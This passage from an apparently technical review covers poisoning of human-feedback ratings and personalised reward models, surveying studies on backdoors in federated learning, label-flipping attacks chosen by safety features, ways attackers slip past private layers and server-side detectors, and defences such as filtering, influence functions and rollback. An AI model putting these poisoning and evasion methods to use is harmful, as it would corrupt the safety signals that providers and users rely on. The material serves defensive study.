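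The assumption excludes the example with two answers, where more detail always came with less warmth. Even when it holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights leave some room to gain. With $d$ qualities and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the possible gain is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the data cover the relevant answers well, the loss of total benefit is at most proportional to

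$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. The second term stays small only if each labeller's number of comparisons grows faster than the square of the number of labellers. Contributor caps push in the opposite direction, since a provider that accepts five ratings per account can't estimate anyone's weights accurately.

The guarantee applies to one labeller acting alone. If 400 fake accounts join 4,000 honest ones, they can reverse the sign of a median weight, but only where honest users are split more closely than 55 to 45 on that sign.

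### Attackers who watch the model and adapt

Many systems keep training as ratings arrive, so an attacker can see how the model changes and adjust the next false rating. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the long-run average damage any such attacker can do. They assume that each incoming rating has a fixed probability of being false and that no rating can exceed a set magnitude.

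For a linear model with weights $\theta$, each rating $z$ changes the weights according to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \sigma\eta)\,\theta + \eta z,$$

or leaves out the last term if the model already fits that rating well enough. Here $z$ is the list of numbers describing the response, multiplied by its score, and its length is at most one. A rating can therefore add a change of at most $\eta$, the step size. The factor $1 - \sigma\eta$ makes the model slowly forget. At the strongest settings the researchers list for their search, the direct effect of a rating halves after about 2,300 updates. At the weakest, it takes about 4.6 million.

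Forgetting removes honest ratings as well as false ones, so the researchers choose settings based on the sum of the expected error without an attack and a multiple of the worst-case error under attack. They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable, while better ones reduced the maximum damage an attack could do.

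The test used a very simple reward model, which computed scores from 30 numbers derived from BERT, an older language model. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, so the certificate doesn't yet cover the reward models that companies train today. The certificate also takes the proportion of false ratings as given, and in the image experiments that proportion was between 1% and 5%. In the central example, a cap of five would keep the false proportion below 5% only if the attacker had no more than 210 accounts.

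### Whom the limits hurt

Honest people also submit many ratings. Suppose 20 speakers of a less common language submit 100 ratings each. Together, they have the same influence as the attacker who submitted 2,000 from one account. A cap of five ratings per person leaves the group with 100 and discards the other 95%, which the model could have used to learn about answers in their language.

The cap doesn't make up for this by protecting better against a coordinated attack. If the 20 speakers agree, an attacker needs 21 accounts to outvote them whether the cap is five ratings or 100. But with a cap of five, those accounts have to submit only 101 false ratings, compared with 2,001 with a cap of 100.

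The cap hurts expert users in the same way. If a doctor carefully checked 500 medical answers, only 1% of that work would count. A provider could give verified specialists a higher cap, but it would have to decide who qualifies, and the specialists' accounts would become more valuable to steal or buy.

The more often honest people rate, the more of their feedback a cap discards. Only about one in 1,000 messages to Meta's chatbot received a love reaction, so an average user would have to exchange about 5,000 messages to reach a cap of five. A strict cap on such rare signals would discard little. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest users do, for example at the median. That would restrict about half of them, so a provider that values its heavy users would want a much higher cap.

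Huang and colleagues warn that users may behave differently once they have to identify themselves. If a chatbot required login, people who want to stay anonymous might rate fewer answers on subjects such as health or sex, leaving fewer honest ratings to counter false ones.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts, such as those in one language, equal weight in the total, because an attacker can manipulate a ranking with honest votes by choosing which prompts to ask. In a simulation, an attacker raised one model from 33rd place to 18th by repeatedly asking questions in Hungarian, where that model did unusually well, and voting honestly. Equal weights would stop large numbers of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking and would give small language communities more influence. But a language with 100 honest votes would then count as much as one with 10,000, and an attacker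 targeting the smaller language would have to outvote only those 100.

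## Does keeping personal adapters apart from the shared weights contain the damage?

Keeping personal adapters separate reliably contains the damage only if the shared weights are no longer trained on users' data. If that training continues, giving each user a private final layer stops simple backdoors, but attacks in three later studies got past this defense, often more than 80% of the time. All of these experiments used classifiers, mostly of images, so applying the results to reward models takes some inference.

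Keeping personal adapters separate from the shared weights restricts which weights one account can change, while a contributor cap limits how far that account can move the shared ones.

### Four designs

Personalised systems differ in how much of one user's feedback can reach other people. From most to least:

- Everything is shared. All users' feedback trains one complete model. Users may also have personal copies, but these start from the shared model or stay close to it.
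- Part is shared. Each user has some private parameters, such as a weight vector or the final layer of a network, and everyone's feedback keeps training the rest.
- The provider releases shared updates in stages. New feedback immediately changes only the user's private parameters. It enters the shared part later, in a new version that the provider has reviewed.
- The shared part is frozen. The provider trains it once, on data from people it has vetted, and users' feedback never changes it.

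In the first design, a personal copy gives weak protection. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested older backdoor attacks on systems where a penalty kept each personal model close to the shared one. The attacks worked about 90% of the time on the shared model and usually 60% to 80% of the time on the personal models. Without the penalty, the rate on personal models fell to 10%. The penalty lets users learn from one another, but it also passed the backdoor to their personal models.

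### Why a private final layer blocks a simple backdoor

The case for separation comes from 600 image-classification experiments by Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. They tested four backdoor attacks on six ways of personalising a federated model. One malicious client among 100 or 200 joined every tenth round and trained on falsely labelled images containing a trigger, such as a small grid of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images made up 0.55% of the training data.

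Personalization gave little protection when clients shared the whole model. On the larger of two networks, the most effective attack worked on 97.5% of triggered images with plain federated averaging and 95.6% with Ditto, which gives each client a personal model tied to the shared one. In another test, clients retrained the finished model on their own images for up to 50 passes, and the attack's success rate didn't change.

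FedRep, which shares everything except the final layer, kept the success rate of the most effective attack below 20% and of the others below 10%. The second best was FedBN, which keeps private only the layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network.

This works because each client trains its own final layer. In an image classifier, a feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and the final layer turns those numbers into a choice of category. When Qin and colleagues plotted the output of FedRep's shared extractor, most of the triggered images formed a single cluster, so the extractor had learned to recognise the trigger. But an honest client's final layer had trained only on that client's clean images, so it had never learned to connect the trigger with the category the attacker wanted.

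Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got the same result in *FL-PLAS* by swapping parts between clean and backdoored networks that classified handwritten digits. A network with a clean extractor and a backdoored final layer gave the attacker's answer every time, while one with a backdoored extractor and a clean final layer gave it 10% of the time, about chance for ten digits.

However, the backdoor remains in the shared weights, and the private parameters suppress it without removing it. Fan and colleagues took models with backdoored shared weights and trained only the private parameters, for 15 steps, on a mixture of clean and triggered images. The attack then worked nearly every time, compared with about 10% of the time when a clean model got the same training.

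The protection also depends on users differing from one another. On the larger network, FedBN gave protection when clients had different mixtures of photographs but not when they all had similar ones, presumably because their private layers then ended up nearly alike.

### Three attacks that got through

A private final layer protects its owner only if the trigger's features differ from those it was trained on. If the shared extractor gives a triggered image features similar to those of ordinary images in the attacker's chosen category, even an uncorrupted final layer will put it in that category. Three studies found that attackers who control the software on their own devices can exploit this weakness.

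*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 clients, two of them malicious, in a system that kept the last layers private. Its attack worked on 94% of handwritten digits, 81% of pictures of clothing and 59% of CIFAR-10 photographs. An attack of the kind Qin and colleagues had tested worked on only 14% of the digits.

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack in which ten of 100 clients were malicious. The attack succeeded against FedRep between 93% and 100% of the time on three image datasets and one dataset of network traffic, and it did at least as well against FedBN on nearly all of them. Fan and colleagues also used ten malicious clients out of 100, and on CIFAR-10 their own attack succeeded 98% of the time against FedRep and 82% against FedBN. In all three studies the models stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary inputs, so a user would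 have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Each team also added robust aggregation on the server. The table shows what happened with Multi-Krum.

| Study | Malicious clients | Data | Private final layer alone | With Multi-Krum as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 2 of 50 | Handwritten digits | 94% | 9%, then 71% after the attackers adapted |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 of 100 | Clothing | 93% | 92% |
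| Fan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 96% |

The coordinate-wise median did better against the attack by Fan and colleagues, cutting its success rate to 77% with FedRep and 51% with FedBN. But it made FedRep about ten percentage points less accurate on clean photographs.

Qin and colleagues had proposed another remedy, in which each client resets its final layer after training and relearns it from its own data. On their larger network with plain averaging, this reduced the success rate of the most effective attack from 97.5% to 47.2% and slightly improved accuracy. It helped much less against the attack by Ye and colleagues, which still succeeded 89% of the time.

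A real service with thousands of participants per round would be harder to attack than the one Ye and colleagues simulated, unless the attacker had many devices or the server accepted oversized updates. Their two malicious clients joined every round once the attack began, and with only five participants per round, they supplied two-fifths of the updates. The lone client in the earlier study had neither advantage. With one malicious client, the attack still succeeded 54% of the time on CIFAR-10, but that client supplied a fifth of the updates. The basic version of the attack became much weaker when the malicious clients attacked only once every 16 rounds.

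Measured success rates also depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Lyu and colleagues found that an older attack, in which malicious clients trained on poisoned data, worked against FedRep 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. Fan and colleagues tried six older attacks on FedRep with the same dataset and the same share of malicious clients, and none succeeded more than 28% of the time. Both teams tested three of these six attacks. Lyu and colleagues measured success rates of 56%, 51% and 11% for them, while Fan and colleagues measured 28%, 20% and 23%. Because the differences are so large, neither the early reassuring figures nor the later alarming ones can be used to estimate the success rate on another system.

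The three studies agree that separation cannot be relied on to stop attacks while malicious clients can still train the shared part of the model. The provider also can't fix this just by sharing less. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that sharing six layers instead of seven cut the success of older attacks by more than 40% and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. However, their own attack reached its 59% success rate with six shared layers. Sharing even fewer layers improved security but made the model considerably less accurate.

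### A later defence built on the same idea

FL-PLAS, a defence Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, also keeps the final layer on each client's device. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need an honest majority. With 90 of 100 clients malicious, a trigger attack on CIFAR-10 worked 5% of the time, compared with 35% under plain averaging. The model was 76% accurate on clean photographs, compared with 79% when nobody attacked.

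Another test is closer to false preferences because it used unaltered photographs. Malicious clients labelled green cars as birds, and the resulting model made this mistake 46% of the time under plain averaging and 0.4% of the time under FL-PLAS. FL-PLAS was much weaker against mislabelled pictures of a very rare kind, where the attack still succeeded 47% of the time. This fits the pattern in preference data, where rare subjects are the easiest to attack.

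Zhang and colleagues didn't test FL-PLAS against the three stronger attacks, and there is reason to doubt that it would stop them. In FL-PLAS, each client trains its whole model and sends the server everything except the final layer. FedPer, which Ye and colleagues had attacked, works in almost exactly the same way. The good results at 90% malicious clients therefore show that a private layer can withstand many unsophisticated attackers, but not that it can withstand a few capable ones.

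### A personalised reward model keeps less private

None of these five studies tested an attack on a personalised reward model, and Bose and colleagues' experiments on LoRe included no attackers. The conclusions below about reward models are inferred from their equations.

LoRe keeps far fewer weights private than FedRep does. With ten categories, the final layer of ResNet-18, the larger network Qin and colleagues tested, has about 5,000 weights. In FedRep, each client learns these weights alone, so each client determines how the shared features map to categories. A LoRe user has perhaps eight private weights. The mapping from features to scores is mostly in the matrix of reward directions, $V$, which all users share. If false ratings distort one of those directions, they affect every user who gives it any weight. Those users can respond only by giving the whole direction less weight, including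 the parts they liked.

Users' personal weights may also be too similar to block much of the damage. Private layers protected clients best when their data differed most. The attack by Ye and colleagues succeeded 18% of the time when CIFAR-10 was divided most unevenly among clients, and 68% of the time when it was divided most evenly. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal deviations from the average weights made almost no difference to accuracy on real people's choices. If most users' weights are close to the average, a change to the shared weights that suits the attacker's account will carry over to nearly everyone.

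### How LoRe's constraint limits a rating

LoRe does have one useful safeguard. A rating's pull on the shared directions is proportional to the length of the user's weight vector, $w_u$. Because LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to one, none of them can exceed one, so squaring them can't make them larger:

$$\|w_u\|^2 = \sum_k w_{u,k}^2 \;\le\; \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1.$$

The earlier limit on a single rating, $\eta\,\|\Delta\|\,\|w_u\|$, therefore never exceeds $\eta\,\|\Delta\|$. The length of $w_u$ is 1 for a user who cares about a single direction and about 0.35 for a user who gives eight directions equal weight. So a rating from someone who appears to have one strong taste can have almost three times as much influence as a rating from someone with balanced tastes.

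Unconstrained weights have no such limit. Take the earlier example with two reward directions, where $V$ is the identity matrix, the step size is 0.1 and the two responses differ by (1, 0). If a LoRe user with weights (1, 0) chooses the response that the model scores lower for them, the top-left entry of $V$ falls from 1 to about 0.93. Without the constraint, a user could have weights of (10, 0), and the same choice would reduce that entry to almost zero. One rating would then erase the first direction for everybody. Real training uses much smaller steps and averages over many ratings, but the ratio between the two users' effects would be similar.

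The constraint limits each rating but not the number of accounts, and a compromised device could bypass it, so a federated version would still need clipping.

How much is shared also depends on the version of LoRe. In the simplest one, the shared part is a single matrix on top of a fixed pretrained model. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace the matrix with a small neural network or adjust the pretrained model's earlier layers with LoRA. In those versions, the constraint still limits the signal entering the shared network, but the resulting weight changes also depend on the network itself.

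### Freezing the shared directions

LoRe already keeps the shared directions fixed while it fits a new user's weights. If the provider never trains those directions again, false ratings can't affect other users. They change only the weights of the accounts that submit them, no matter how many ratings or accounts someone uses. In a federated system, devices would no longer need to send updates, so a compromised device would have no way to change the shared weights.

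To contain the damage, the provider must freeze every shared parameter, including any average learned from all users' choices. The method in *Personalize at Test Time* learns such an average, so if the provider froze only the part that scores the images, one user's poisoned feedback could still affect other users through the average.

False ratings could also affect other users after the reward model is trained, if a provider used everyone's personalised scores to train one language model for all users. The ratings would change the personal weights, and through them the responses other people receive. LoRe fits well with a method that avoids this, in which the provider trains one language model for each reward direction and combines them in the user's proportions when generating a response. The image method also leaves the generator unchanged, and uses the personal reward only to search for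 a better starting point for each picture.

Freezing also makes the shared part easier to check, at least in LoRe. Because a user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, the user's margin between two responses is a weighted average of the margins from the separate directions, $m_k$:

$$\min_k m_k \;\le\; m_u \;\le\; \max_k m_k.$$

Suppose the directions score a safe answer above a dangerous one by 2, 1 and 0.5 points. Every user's model then scores the safe answer at least 0.5 points higher, and no amount of false feedback can change that. A provider can therefore test a few directions instead of millions of personal models, although the guarantee covers only the pairs it tests. Negative weights would break the guarantee, since a weight of −1 on the first direction alone would put the dangerous answer two points ahead. But ruling them out also prevents an honest user from expressing a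 taste that contradicts all the directions.

Keeping personal adapters separate doesn't help if the shared model was trained on bad data. *Personalize at Test Time* trained its scoring model on about 36,000 pairs of images that users of a public dataset had compared. Freezing such a model would also preserve the effects of any poisoned comparisons. The original data therefore needs to come from vetted contributors, who will probably be fewer and less varied than the users they represent.

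### What isolation costs

The obvious drawback is that the shared part stops learning. Tastes change and people ask about new subjects, but the reward directions still reflect the choices of the people who trained them.

The available measurements suggest that keeping users' feedback out of the shared scoring model lowers accuracy modestly in the short run. *Personalize at Test Time* predicted 77.1% of choices correctly for users who had supplied 31 to 60 training pairs. When the researchers stopped using those pairs to retrain the shared scoring model, accuracy fell to 75.2%. Using one set of weights for all users gave 69.3%, so a frozen scoring model with personal weights kept most of the benefit of personalisation on this dataset.

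The results for LoRe support the same conclusion. Bose and colleagues trained the shared directions on choices from 20 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, then tested 20 others who had supplied 50 choices each. Increasing the training data from 100 to 150 choices per person raised accuracy for the new people from 66.2% to 66.7%, which is less than the variation between runs. But both experiments tested people on the kind of task the shared part had already learned, so they don't show how a frozen model would handle new kinds of questions that arise later.

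The drawbacks mostly affect users with few ratings, because they depend most on the shared part. A newcomer will get good predictions at once if their tastes resemble those of the vetted contributors, but worse ones if the provider never consulted their community. Other members of that community can't help by rating more, because their feedback stays in their own adapters. Larger personal adapters may not solve this, because adapting parameters to a small amount of one user's feedback increases the risk of overfitting, where the model fits those few choices but predicts new ones badly, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Using Context Is Not Enough*.

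### A personal model can still go wrong for its owner

Keeping adapters separate protects other users, but not a user whose own feedback trains the model to behave badly. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, some users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even if the shared weights were frozen, those users could still train their own adapters to score such answers highly. Someone who took over another person's account could also retrain that person's adapter.

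A penalty on deviation slows this drift, especially at first, but sets no hard limit, so a persistent user will eventually overcome it. *Personalize at Test Time* subtracts $\gamma_b\|b_u\|^2$ from the quantity it maximises, where $b_u$ is the difference between the user's weights and the population's, and $\gamma_b$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the population prefers muted colours to bright ones by one point, the model predicts a 27% chance that a new user will choose a bright image over a muted one. For a user who always chooses the bright image, with $\gamma_b$ at 1 and the population's weights fixed, that prediction rises to 34% after one choice, 66% after ten, 93% after 100 and 99% after 1,000.

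The method that Wang and colleagues propose has a different weakness. It starts every user from the same shared weights and adjusts a copy of some of them when the user needs a prediction. Each past choice changes the copy $W$ by

$$\eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top},$$

where $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ represent the chosen and rejected responses and $v$ is a direction associated with high reward. This formula has no error term, so a choice that the model already predicted moves the weights as far as a surprising one. A hundred nearly identical choices would move them roughly a hundred times as far as one. None of this reaches other users, because each copy serves only its owner. But the owner would need some limit on repeated ratings, even in a system that no longer needs one to protect everyone else.

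A common alternative is to leave the weights alone and put the user's past choices into the model's prompt. Wang and colleagues found that these models' predictions depend little on which response the user preferred. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the prompt, about 86% of the model's correct predictions stayed the same. False ratings would do little damage to such a personal model, but only because ratings of any kind have little effect on it.

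### Releasing shared updates in stages

Staged release is meant to avoid the main drawback of freezing. The user's own adapter responds to new ratings immediately, while the shared part stays fixed between releases. Every few weeks or months, the provider trains a candidate for the next shared version on the accumulated feedback, compares it with the current version, and either releases or rejects it. The published studies of private layers didn't test this arrangement, so the case for it is based on how the models work.

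Its main advantage is that an interval of weeks allows far more testing than Cursor's five-hour cycle. The provider can also undo a bad release because it still has the old version. It can leave out recent or suspicious accounts without making the product less responsive for their owners.

However, the review has to look for dormant changes. Fan and colleagues showed that a backdoor in the shared weights can have almost no effect until the private parameters adapt to it. A LoRe direction that most users give no weight could contain a similar problem. A test with the average user's weights would miss the problem, but it would affect the first new user whose choices matched that direction. Reviewers should therefore test each direction separately and, if user weights are unconstrained, also test unusual combinations of directions.

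New shared weights can also make the old personal ones wrong. Suppose a user has weights of 0.9 for brevity and 0.1 for formality. Training can learn these two directions in either order, so the next version might swap them. The old weights would then apply 0.9 to formality and 0.1 to brevity, making that user's assistant formal and long-winded even though nobody had submitted a false rating. To prevent this, the provider has to refit every user's weights at each release, which requires either storing users' past ratings or leaving the ratings on their devices and refitting there.

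## Can poisoned feedback be detected before training or removed afterwards?

Providers can catch some poisoned feedback before training, mainly the kinds they already know how to recognise, such as ratings that reward dangerous advice. A false opinion about a phone is harder to catch because it looks like anyone else's opinion. After training, the surest remedy is to retrain without the bad ratings, but this can fail unless the provider finds nearly all of them. In tests, quicker methods usually left some of the damage.

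A provider can look for poison in single ratings, in an account's history, in the updates that devices upload, and in the finished model.

### Ratings and accounts that look wrong

The simplest check scores both responses with a separate reward model and flags the user's rating if the rejected response scores higher. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied this check to public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and found a non-negligible number of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. There is no sign that anyone had poisoned these datasets, so the mismatches presumably came from careless labels, differences in taste or the reward model's own mistakes.

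The check catches ratings that contradict the model's prediction. These ratings move the shared weights furthest, so they include both the ones that could do the most harm and the honest ones that would teach the model the most.

An account's history gives more evidence than a single rating, but inconsistency in that history is a poor sign of poisoning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in two datasets of people's scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, the typical annotator routinely treated similar prompts inconsistently. A vendor who marks down every answer that recommends a competitor would be more consistent than most honest users.

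### Which ratings teach a reward model about safety?

A provider worried about one kind of harm can look inside the reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses in safety data, asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept the 32 with the top rating.

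They then scored every comparison by

$$\frac{\Phi(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\Phi(y_r)}{|y_r|},$$

where $\Phi$ is the total activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, and $|y|$ is the length of the text. A comparison with a high score strongly teaches the reward model to prefer safe answers.

An attacker could use this score to choose which labels to reverse. Shi and colleagues tried this on a set of about 102,000 comparisons and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard test.

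| Labels reversed | How chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | At random | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| 0.5% | By safety features | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| 5% | At random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% | By difference in reward | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5% | By safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels raised the model's error rate on safety from 5% to 13%, and reversing ten times as many raised it to 25%. Chat accuracy stayed slightly above its starting level. In a smaller model, reversing 0.5% of the labels lowered safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%, and reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8%.

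The same score can help clean a dataset. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the larger model's safety accuracy to 96.5% and its chat accuracy to 90.9%. Removing 10% helped safety slightly less, probably because it also discarded useful borderline cases.

Shi and colleagues cleaned the original data, not the data they had poisoned, so they didn't test whether cleaning would undo their own attack. The formula suggests it might. Reversing a label swaps the two terms and changes the sign of the score, so the highest-scoring comparisons would become some of the lowest-scoring, and the provider would remove them early. To do this, the provider would need features from a reward model that the attacker hasn't corrupted, and would need to know what to protect.

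### Tracing a mistake back to its ratings

Influence functions work in the other direction, from a reward model's mistakes to the ratings that caused them. The provider needs a small set of trusted comparisons. For each training rating $i$, the method estimates how quickly the model's total loss on the trusted set, $L$, would rise if that rating counted slightly more:

$$I_i = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

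The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the rating changes the parameters. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how strongly the rest of the data limits that change. Multiplying by $\nabla L$ gives the effect on the trusted comparisons, and a positive result means the rating does harm.

Influence functions find ratings that disagree with the trusted set, whatever the reason for the disagreement. In the earlier vote, answer A received 70 honest ratings, while B received 30 honest ratings and 20 false ones. If the trusted set contains one comparison, which favours A, every rating for B has an influence of +1 and every rating for A about −0.71. The method then flags all 50 ratings for B, including the 30 honest ones. If the trusted comparison favours B, the method instead flags all 70 ratings for A, which are all honest.

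In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter reward model. In one test they altered 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers, and in another they altered 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The method ranked a randomly chosen altered label as more harmful than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The figure fell to 62% when they came from another dataset.

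The team also searched Anthropic's original dataset for labels that favoured long answers. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method is therefore a good way to choose labels for human review, but deleting everything it flagged would have removed almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

A provider could assess a whole account by adding up the influence of its ratings. Min and colleagues used influence scores in a more informative way with two simulated labellers, an expert who rated 432 pairs and a non-expert who rated 8,218. The two gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers used the scores to find which of the non-expert's labels conflicted with the expert's, then adjusted the non-expert's weights. Agreement between the two rose by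 15.8%. For a real account, this method could reveal that someone consistently rewards verbosity, but not whether they sincerely like it. It would reveal very little about accounts with only one rating each.

The method is practical for a provider that holds the ratings centrally. For 100,000 comparisons, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. At 256 kilobytes per comparison, the compressed gradients would fill about 26 gigabytes. A provider could keep them and run a new search whenever someone reported a suspicious answer.

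### Filters on users' devices

A federated server never receives the ratings, so any filter that reads them has to run where they are stored. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter small enough for a phone, a classifier with 25 million parameters trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety model with eight billion. When the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe, the device creates a new comparison in which a standard refusal is preferred to the original unsafe response, then trains on that with DPO instead of discarding the example.

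In the experiment, ten clients trained a small Qwen model on about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. Before training, the model complied with 10.8% of a standard set of harmful requests. Training on the unfiltered data raised this to 30.8%, while FedDetox kept it to 14.0%. Discarding the flagged examples without adding refusals gave 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from the added refusals. The model trained with FedDetox still answered 94.4% of a set of harmless prompts, but it scored 38.9% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 45.8% after training on harmless data alone.

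Zhu and colleagues assume that users don't know their data is harmful and don't want to interfere. An attacker can remove the filter from their own phone, so it only screens data from honest users.

The same is true of *ProtegoFed*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), which addresses the case where clients are honest organisations whose data includes poisoned examples from malicious users. Robust aggregation usually fails here because the poisoned examples affect every client's update.

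ProtegoFed looks for backdoors, which make many different inputs produce the same output. A model learns this simple pattern faster than ordinary answers, and it leaves a recognisable mark in the gradients. The filter runs once before training:

1. Each client computes a gradient for every example, converts it into frequencies (much as audio software separates bass from treble) and groups similar examples.
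2. It sends the server the average of its largest group, which should be the clean one.
3. The server groups these averages, and sends back the centre of the largest group.
4. Each client repeats its own grouping with this centre included, and keeps only the examples that fall in the same group.

The exchange helps clients whose own data is mostly poisoned. When poison was spread most unevenly, clients found only about half of it alone but nearly all of it with the server's help. In the main tests, with 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned, the filter found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoors never worked. The filter took about 1% of the total training time, but training finished sooner than without it because removing the poisoned examples left less data to process. On clean data, the filter's false alarms lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

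Zhao and colleagues also tested malicious clients that skipped the filter and sent the server misleading averages. Honest clients still found almost all the poison in their own data. But when 40% of clients were malicious, their updates carried the backdoor into the shared model, where it worked about 40% of the time. Adding a second filter on the server brought the success rate back to zero.

The experiments used example answers, not ratings, and nearly all the backdoors had a single fixed output. A false preference may not be detectable in the same way, since its gradient can be identical to that of an honest preference.

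### Reading an uploaded adapter

A server can also inspect the updates. In an earlier study, harmful updates were hard to distinguish from honest ones, but Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, did much better by training a detector on labelled examples of both. The detector is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a client is malicious. Its input is the direction, but not the size, of the client's changes to one half of the LoRA adapter in the model's first layer. The server gives suspicious clients less weight and skips a round if nearly all the participants look malicious.

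When three of ten clients were malicious, a Llama model trained with plain averaging responded safely to 51.7% of harmful requests, according to an automatic check. Multi-Krum raised this to 60.2%, and Safe-FedLLM's best version raised it to 91.9%, about the same as training without attackers. Safe-FedLLM still worked when half the clients were malicious. It added 3.2% to the training time.

Attackers who control their own software could evade that best version. The detector becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, so each client also trains a second adapter from a fixed starting point, which the server uses only for detection. A malicious client could train this second adapter on harmless data while poisoning the one used to update the shared model. The attackers in the main experiments didn't try this. A version that checks the update the server uses would be harder to fool this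 way, but it scored 84.4% on Llama and only 69.0% on Qwen, compared with the best version's 97.9% on Qwen.

The detector also needs labelled examples of the attack. Tao and colleagues trained it on the same sources of harmful data that their attackers used. They acknowledge that a detector trained for one model may work poorly on another, and that all clients must start their adapters from the same random numbers. The server also needs access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

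### Why ordinary tests miss targeted poisoning

If an attacker reverses a reward model's preferences on a subject that accounts for one in 10,000 prompts, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing nothing on that subject. In one ProtegoFed test, a model trained on clean data answered 45.9% of ordinary questions correctly, while a poisoned model answered 46.4% correctly even though its backdoor worked 98% of the time.

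A provider can test a reward model for a specific bias by changing only one detail of an answer, such as a brand name, and checking whether the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for several biases and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. Fine-tuning on examples designed to counter the biases reduced the average error by only 6.9%, so the biases were hard to remove even after they were identified.

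These tests find only what someone thinks to look for. A provider can list popular brands and disputed medical claims, but it can't list every phrase that might serve as a secret trigger. Broad searches also raise false alarms. If a provider tested 1,000 brands with a 5% false alarm rate, it would expect about 50 false alarms even if nobody had attacked. Even a real change in a brand's score may come from honest users changing their minds, so the provider still has to examine the ratings behind it.

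### Keeping records and rolling back

Examining those ratings requires a record of which account submitted each one and which versions of the model it helped train. But records don't establish that a label is right. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a system that records how each safety label follows from fixed rules and from attributes that a language model assigns to the prompt and response. Anyone can reproduce the label, but if the language model misreads a prompt, the error can affect the labels for every response to that prompt.

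Such records conflict with the practice of separating feedback from user IDs, as Anthropic does. A provider could replace each ID with a permanent random code and then remove all of one account's ratings without storing the person's name beside them. But the ratings would still be linked to one another, and together they might be enough to identify the person.

The fastest repair is to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the provider has to know when the poisoning began. If an attacker added false ratings slowly over six months, the last clean version is six months old, and restoring it discards everything the shared model learned from honest users since then. In a personalised system, the provider must also restore or refit users' personal weights.

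### Retraining when some poison remains

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld point out in *Hard to Forget* that retraining from scratch without a user's data removes its influence completely but takes a lot of computing time. A reward model that learns only a small matrix on top of fixed embeddings may need only a modest amount. But if the provider has already used the poisoned scores to train a language model, it has to repeat that training too, because correcting the reward model doesn't change the language model.

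Retraining can also fail if the provider misses some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data for image classifiers. Removing 80% of the manipulated images and retraining wasn't enough to remove the harm. The remaining images made up 0.2% of the data, and in a backdoor attack nothing in the clean data contradicts them.

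False ratings on a contested subject should be easier to correct. In the earlier example, 41 false ratings put answer B ahead by 71 to 70. If the provider finds 80% of them and removes 33, A leads by 70 to 38, which restores most of the gap in scores that honest ratings alone would produce. If nobody else has rated the subject, the eight remaining false ratings still all favor the same answer.

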